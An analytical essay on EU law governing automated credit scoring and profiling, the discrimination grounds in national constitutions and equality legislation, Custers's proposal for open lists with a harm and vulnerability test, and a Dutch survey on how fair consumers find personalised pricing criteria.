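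The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the client "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency would not have to explain the score, and the lender generally could not explain it. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if no one invokes it. The article exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that a law authorises. Such a law must require safeguards against errors and discriminatory effects.

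The judgment closes much of the gap between one profile and the next, but it relied on a finding that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. It is less certain whether the rule would cover a credit score that makes up half of an insurance premium score, and a company that combines twenty weak scores may escape it.

In the second case, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, although her score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The case was still pending when Custers and Vrabec published their paper. According to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the agency had to describe the procedure and principles it had actually applied, so that she could understand which of her data it had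 used and how. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough to meet this requirement. It might also be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

This answers part of Custers's objection. If the broker in the insurance example told the customer that 10 more points of income would raise her credit score by 6, she would learn the weight of income without seeing the algorithm. She could also notice that the broker had her income wrong. The insurer's explanation might still mislead her. If the insurer varied her income but kept her credit score fixed, it would report an effect of 5 points, when the full effect, including the change in her credit score, is 8.

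She would still not know whether the data on other customers justify the weights. Under the court's ruling, a company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. National law may not impose a general rule that excludes access to trade secrets.

Custers and Vrabec had proposed something similar, in which data protection authorities would examine inferences as trusted third parties. They wanted to amend the GDPR so that an authority could invoke people's rights for them, with their consent. Article 58 already lets authorities order a company to correct or erase personal data, which is more than this proposal implies they can do. Authorities are also better placed than any one customer to look for discrimination, because that requires comparing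 groups, as in the Dutch student grant case.

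## Which grounds of discrimination the law should protect

Which groups an authority should compare depends on the discrimination grounds in the law. In his 2023 comparison of European constitutions, Custers concluded that the current grounds are probably no longer the right ones.

Custers sees two problems. One is discrimination by proxy, as in the Princeton Review case. The other is that companies can use criteria that people consider unfair but that are not on any list of protected grounds. For example, consumers generally accept that a flight costs less when they book early, but they are much less willing to pay extra for an umbrella when it rains.

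Data mining makes many more of these criteria available because it can sort people into groups such as dog owners, sad teenagers, video gamers and single parents. Custers takes these examples from Sandra Wachter, a legal scholar who argues that anti-discrimination law should protect groups that algorithms create. According to her theory of "artificial immutability", people have no control over these groups, so belonging to one is like having a characteristic from birth. Custers writes that anti-discrimination laws cover none of these groups, but this is not quite right for single parents, because Ireland and several other countries forbid discrimination based on family status.

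Custers's main example of an unlisted criterion is the battery level of an Uber customer's phone. In 2023 he wrote that Uber uses a low battery as a sign that someone will probably pay more for a ride. In *Discriminatiegronden in het digitale tijdperk* (2024), a Dutch essay based on the 2023 paper, he went further and wrote that Uber charges more when the battery is almost empty. He cites a Telegraph article for both claims, but its headline says only that Uber knows such customers are more likely to accept higher prices. Keith Chen, then Uber's head of economic research, said in 2016 that the company did not use this knowledge to set prices. The example works as a hypothetical, but Custers does not show that Uber set prices this way.

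### What the constitutions list

Custers compared the constitutions of all 27 EU member states, using English translations from the Constitute Project, an online collection. He sorted the grounds he found into 15 categories. He put race, ethnicity and skin colour in one category and gender, sex and sexual identity in another, although he concedes that this mixes very different concepts.

Religion is the most common ground in the constitutions, followed by gender and race. Sexual orientation, age and health are the least common. Custers writes that about half of the constitutions protect wealth and social status, while a later article he co-wrote puts the number at 11 of 27. The average constitution lists 7 grounds. Bulgaria and Slovakia list 12 each, Belgium and Denmark only 2, and Ireland, Latvia and Luxembourg none.

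Thirteen constitutions protect only the grounds they list. Custers classifies the other 14 as open. Eleven of these end their list with a phrase such as "or other status", and the remaining three simply guarantee equal treatment. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights is also open, as it gives its 15 grounds as examples. These include genetic features, which no national constitution mentions.

The number of grounds a constitution lists is a poor measure of the protection it gives. The three constitutions without a list count as zero in the average, although a general guarantee could cover any ground. Race and skin colour count as two grounds for Slovakia, although Custers puts them in the same category.

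Custers also seems to have misclassified Poland, which he places among the countries with exhaustive lists. Bojarski, in *General legal framework*, quotes Article 32(2) of the Polish constitution, which forbids discrimination in political, social or economic life "for any reason whatsoever". Under Custers's rules, a provision that names no grounds counts as open. The grounds he counted probably come from Article 233, which limits what the state may do in an emergency. Moving Poland would change the totals to 12 exhaustive and 15 open.

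### What ordinary legislation adds

Custers left out ordinary legislation and case law. He explains that constitutions offer the highest level of protection and that other laws are scattered and harder to compare across so many languages. The omission matters a great deal for his subject, because most profilers are companies. Chopin and Germaine (2026), in *A comparative analysis of non-discrimination law in Europe 2025*, a report for the European Commission, explain that constitutional provisions on equality generally do not apply directly or bind only the state. They name ten countries, including the Netherlands and Spain, where these provisions also apply between private parties. Elsewhere, a customer with a complaint about an insurer usually needs an ordinary equality law, and those laws can look very different from the constitutions:

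| Country | Constitution, as Custers classifies it | General equality legislation |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Exhaustive, 2 grounds | 18 grounds, including property, health, and physical or genetic features |
| France | Exhaustive | A long list, including place of residence, physical appearance and apparent economic vulnerability |
| Romania | Exhaustive | Open, ending with "any other criterion" |
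| Netherlands | Open | 8 grounds and no open ending; separate acts cover age and disability |
| Ireland | Open, no grounds listed | 10 grounds, including family status and housing assistance |

Custers's standard example of an unprotected criterion is the postcode, but in France place of residence is a protected ground. Eight countries' equality laws list wealth or something close to it, and at least five list genetic characteristics. In the Netherlands, by contrast, the constitution has an open-ended list of grounds, but the main equality act does not.

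The table also weakens Custers's argument that Ireland, Latvia and Luxembourg prove the law does not have to list discrimination grounds. Ireland and Luxembourg list them in their equality acts, and Latvia lists them in several separate laws, so the three countries prove only that a constitution can do without a list.

EU directives have also made protection more uniform than the constitutions suggest. Every member state must forbid discrimination based on ethnic origin in employment, education, housing and the sale of goods and services. At work, member states must also forbid it on grounds of religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. Age and sexual orientation are therefore protected in every EU workplace, although few constitutions mention them. The directives do not cover these four grounds outside work, so a lender that refuses older applicants may break national law in one country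 but not in another. Adding new grounds would not close this gap, because age is already a protected ground.

### Four objections to longer lists

Custers gives four reasons why legislatures cannot solve the problem by adding grounds. One is that legislatures are slow, and people have no protection while they wait. The Netherlands added disability and sexual orientation to its constitution only in 2023. But the Dutch equality act of 1994 already covered sexual orientation, and a later act added disability, so the delay mostly affected constitutional protection.

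Custers also argues that people do not share an understanding of fairness and so cannot agree on which grounds to protect. This makes it hard for a legislature to list protected grounds, but it would be just as hard for a judge to decide what is fair without a list.

His third objection is that companies can get around any list by using proxies. He writes that a law relying on lists alone would have to list every proxy too, which he calls unrealistic in his Dutch essay. The ban on indirect discrimination makes this unnecessary, at least in principle. The Dutch government apologised for its student grant checks although no list of grounds mentions how far students live from their parents.

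However, courts can read that ban narrowly. Chopin and Germaine report that in the 2017 case *Jyske Finans*, the EU's Court of Justice considered less favourable treatment of people born outside the EU and the neighbouring EFTA countries. The court held that this was neither direct nor indirect discrimination on grounds of ethnic origin, because country of birth does not by itself establish ethnicity. Country of birth seems at least as good a proxy for ethnicity as a postcode, so the judgment supports Custers better than his own examples do. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the Dutch equality body, uses a broader definition of race and considers that the court's approach would significantly lower protection in Dutch law.

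The last objection is that enforcement is weak, because indirect discrimination is hard to detect and prove. Xenidis (2025), in *Legal protection against algorithmic discrimination in Europe*, found that even equality bodies have trouble learning which systems public authorities use. When French campaigners asked for the family benefits agency's risk-scoring system, they received the code of earlier versions and a list of variables with parts blacked out. Neither a longer list of grounds nor a general test of fairness would have helped them, and Custers acknowledges that his own proposal would leave enforcement problems in place.

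### Discrimination on several grounds at once

Custers adds that the law usually examines one ground at a time, although people may face discrimination because of a combination of grounds. Lawyers call this intersectional discrimination. In an invented example, an employer receives applications from 400 majority men, 400 majority women, 100 minority men and 100 minority women. It invites half of each of the first three groups to an interview, but only 20 of the minority women.

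The rate is 50% for men and 44% for women when compared by sex, and 50% for the majority and 35% for the minority when compared by ethnicity. Both comparisons understate the disadvantage of minority women, whose rate is 20%. A court might dismiss the difference between men and women as too small to matter and never look at minority women, the group the employer rejects most often.

Custers is right that most national laws do not explicitly address intersectional discrimination. According to Chopin and Germaine, only Spain, since 2022, and Belgium, since 2023, expressly forbid it. Ten countries expressly forbid multiple discrimination, a broader term for discrimination on more than one ground. Custers's claim that the law recognises no degrees of discrimination is too strong, because Croatia and Slovenia treat multiple discrimination as a severe form of discrimination and Romania treats it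 as an aggravating circumstance.

These provisions have had little effect, though. Chopin and Germaine found very few cases, and the number of grounds generally made no difference to the compensation. In 2024 the Dutch equality body acknowledged a claim of intersectional discrimination but decided that it fell outside the scope of its assessment. Custers suggests that courts could deal with such cases more easily if they looked at unfair decisions instead of grounds. A ban like the Belgian or Spanish one would also let a court compare minority women with everyone else, without requiring a new theory of discrimination.

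### Custers's remedy

Custers agrees with Zuiderveen Borgesius and the legal scholar Janneke Gerards, who favour lists that name some grounds and leave room for others. By his account, they argue that the named grounds have symbolic value and give courts a benchmark for judging new ones. Courts can concentrate on whether a criterion is fair, because they do not have to trace it back to a listed ground. Such lists also shift attention from prohibitions to equal opportunities and let courts recognise new grounds without waiting for the legislature.

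In a Finnish case, the credit company Svea Ekonomi refused a man credit because of a score based partly on his sex, age, language and place of residence. Finland's Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal found discrimination on several grounds. The Finnish equality act does not name place of residence as a protected ground, but its list of grounds ends with "other personal characteristics".

An open list of grounds is more flexible than an exhaustive one but provides less legal certainty. An online shop that wants to set prices by phone model can see that an exhaustive list does not mention phones, but with an open list it has to guess what a court would decide. Custers recognises this drawback, and he thinks provisions without any named grounds give companies and courts too little guidance.

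Custers also wants the law to pay more attention to vulnerability. He takes this idea from Martha Fineman, an American legal philosopher, who proposes looking at people's position in institutions and social relationships instead of at protected characteristics. The human rights lawyer Tetyana Krupiy built on Fineman's idea to design a test for automated decisions. Under part of her test, an algorithm discriminates if it creates an unequal relationship between people and so keeps some of them from opportunities.

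Daniel Solove, an American privacy scholar, makes a similar argument about Article 9 of the GDPR. He considers its categories of sensitive data arbitrary and easy to get around with proxies, and would drop the list and regulate harm and risk instead. Custers agrees that seemingly harmless data can cause harm and that people can use sensitive data harmlessly. But he rejects Solove's conclusion, because a list has symbolic value and helps people interpret the law.

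Custers therefore proposes keeping the lists of protected grounds, preferably open ones, and adding a test of harm, vulnerability and fair outcomes. Courts would develop the test case by case, much as the European Court of Human Rights reinterprets human rights as circumstances change. He also suggests, as a possible starting point, that anyone who interferes with equal opportunities should be legally liable.

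Custers calls this a "paradigm shift", which suggests something more radical. He first uses the phrase for a law based on unfair decisions instead of lists of grounds, but a few pages later he writes that he does not want to get rid of the lists. For a country that already has an open list, the change might amount to new guidance on how to read the list's last few words.

Custers's guidance on "other status" is unclear because he proposes two readings that can lead to different results. The first covers any characteristic similar to the listed ones, and the second covers any characteristic that causes similar harm or unfairness. A low phone battery is nothing like religion or ethnicity, since it is temporary and most people have one now and then, but the harm might still be similar if a company exploited someone who urgently needed to get home. Custers says courts could use fairness to decide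 the Uber case, but he does not say how. Consumer law, which he cites as a model, may suit the case better because it already forbids unfair commercial practices regardless of which group the customer belongs to.

The liability rule is the most radical part of the proposal and the least developed. An employer who chooses one of two applicants reduces the other's opportunities, so the rule would need a defence for legitimate choices, like the justification test in existing indirect discrimination law. Custers doesn't say whether his rule would keep that test, or who would have to prove what.

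The Dutch essay makes the same proposal for Article 1 of the Dutch constitution. Since that article already forbids discrimination on "any other grounds whatsoever", the Netherlands has the open list Custers prefers. He suggests that the legislature could shift the wording towards harm and unfairness but does not draft a new version.

### What consumers consider unfair

Custers's proposal depends on knowing which decisions are unfair, and he called for research on this in 2023. Heidary, van der Rest and Custers (2024), in *Discrimination grounds and personalised pricing*, asked 727 Dutch consumers about online shops that set different prices for different people. They tested 25 pricing criteria, from religion to browser type. Each participant rated five of them from 1 to 7 on fairness, personal and social norms, whether the law should forbid their use, and their effect on trust in the market.

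These are some of the average scores:

| Criterion | Use is fair | Law should forbid it |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 2.27 | 5.36 |
| Ethnicity | 2.44 | 5.30 |
| Intelligence | 2.52 | 5.39 |
| Appearance | 2.71 | 5.35 |
| Battery level | 2.79 | 4.84 |
| Disability | 2.83 | 5.01 |
| Income or wealth | 3.45 | 4.32 |
| Location | 3.57 | 4.31 |
| Loyalty status | 3.82 | 4.14 |

Participants considered every criterion more unfair than fair. Criteria that the law already forbids scored an average of 0.43 points lower on fairness than the others. Intelligence and appearance stood out because participants disliked their use about as much as the use of some protected grounds. The article treats both as new grounds, although French equality law already covers physical appearance.

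The study has several weaknesses. The participants were 35 years old on average and 63% were women, although the panel was meant to represent Dutch internet users aged 18 and over. About 145 people rated each criterion. Two of the five sets of criteria contained only characteristics that Dutch or EU law already restricts, although Heidary and colleagues describe the sets as balanced. Battery level appeared with intelligence, appearance, socioeconomic status and browser type, while disability appeared with gender, sexual orientation, marital status and health. The similar scores for battery level and disability therefore come from different people, who had different criteria to compare them with.

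The questions also did not specify whether a price would go up or down. Student status scored only 3.49 for fairness, although student discounts are common and widely accepted. Many participants may have imagined a surcharge or disliked personalised prices of any kind.

Surveys can help a legislature check whether its list of protected grounds matches public opinion and identify criteria that deserve a closer look. They cannot settle what the list should contain, because anti-discrimination law exists partly to protect minorities from the majority. If most people thought it fair to charge Muslims more, that would be a reason to keep religion on the list. The fairly mild scores for wealth don't show that poorer people need no protection. Opinions about prices also may not apply to jobs or loans.

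Heidary and colleagues prefer to examine case by case how companies use data, rather than simply add intelligence and appearance to the protected grounds. They also point out that courts can already recognise new grounds where the law leaves the list open. This is close to what Custers proposed in 2023.

A customer would still have to find out why she was paying more. EU consumer law requires a company to disclose that it has personalised a price automatically, but not which criteria it used. Heidary and colleagues also conclude that the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as keeping logs and having people oversee decisions, do not seem to apply to personalised pricing. If an app did charge more when a phone's battery was low, its customers might learn that the price was personalised but not that the battery was the reason.
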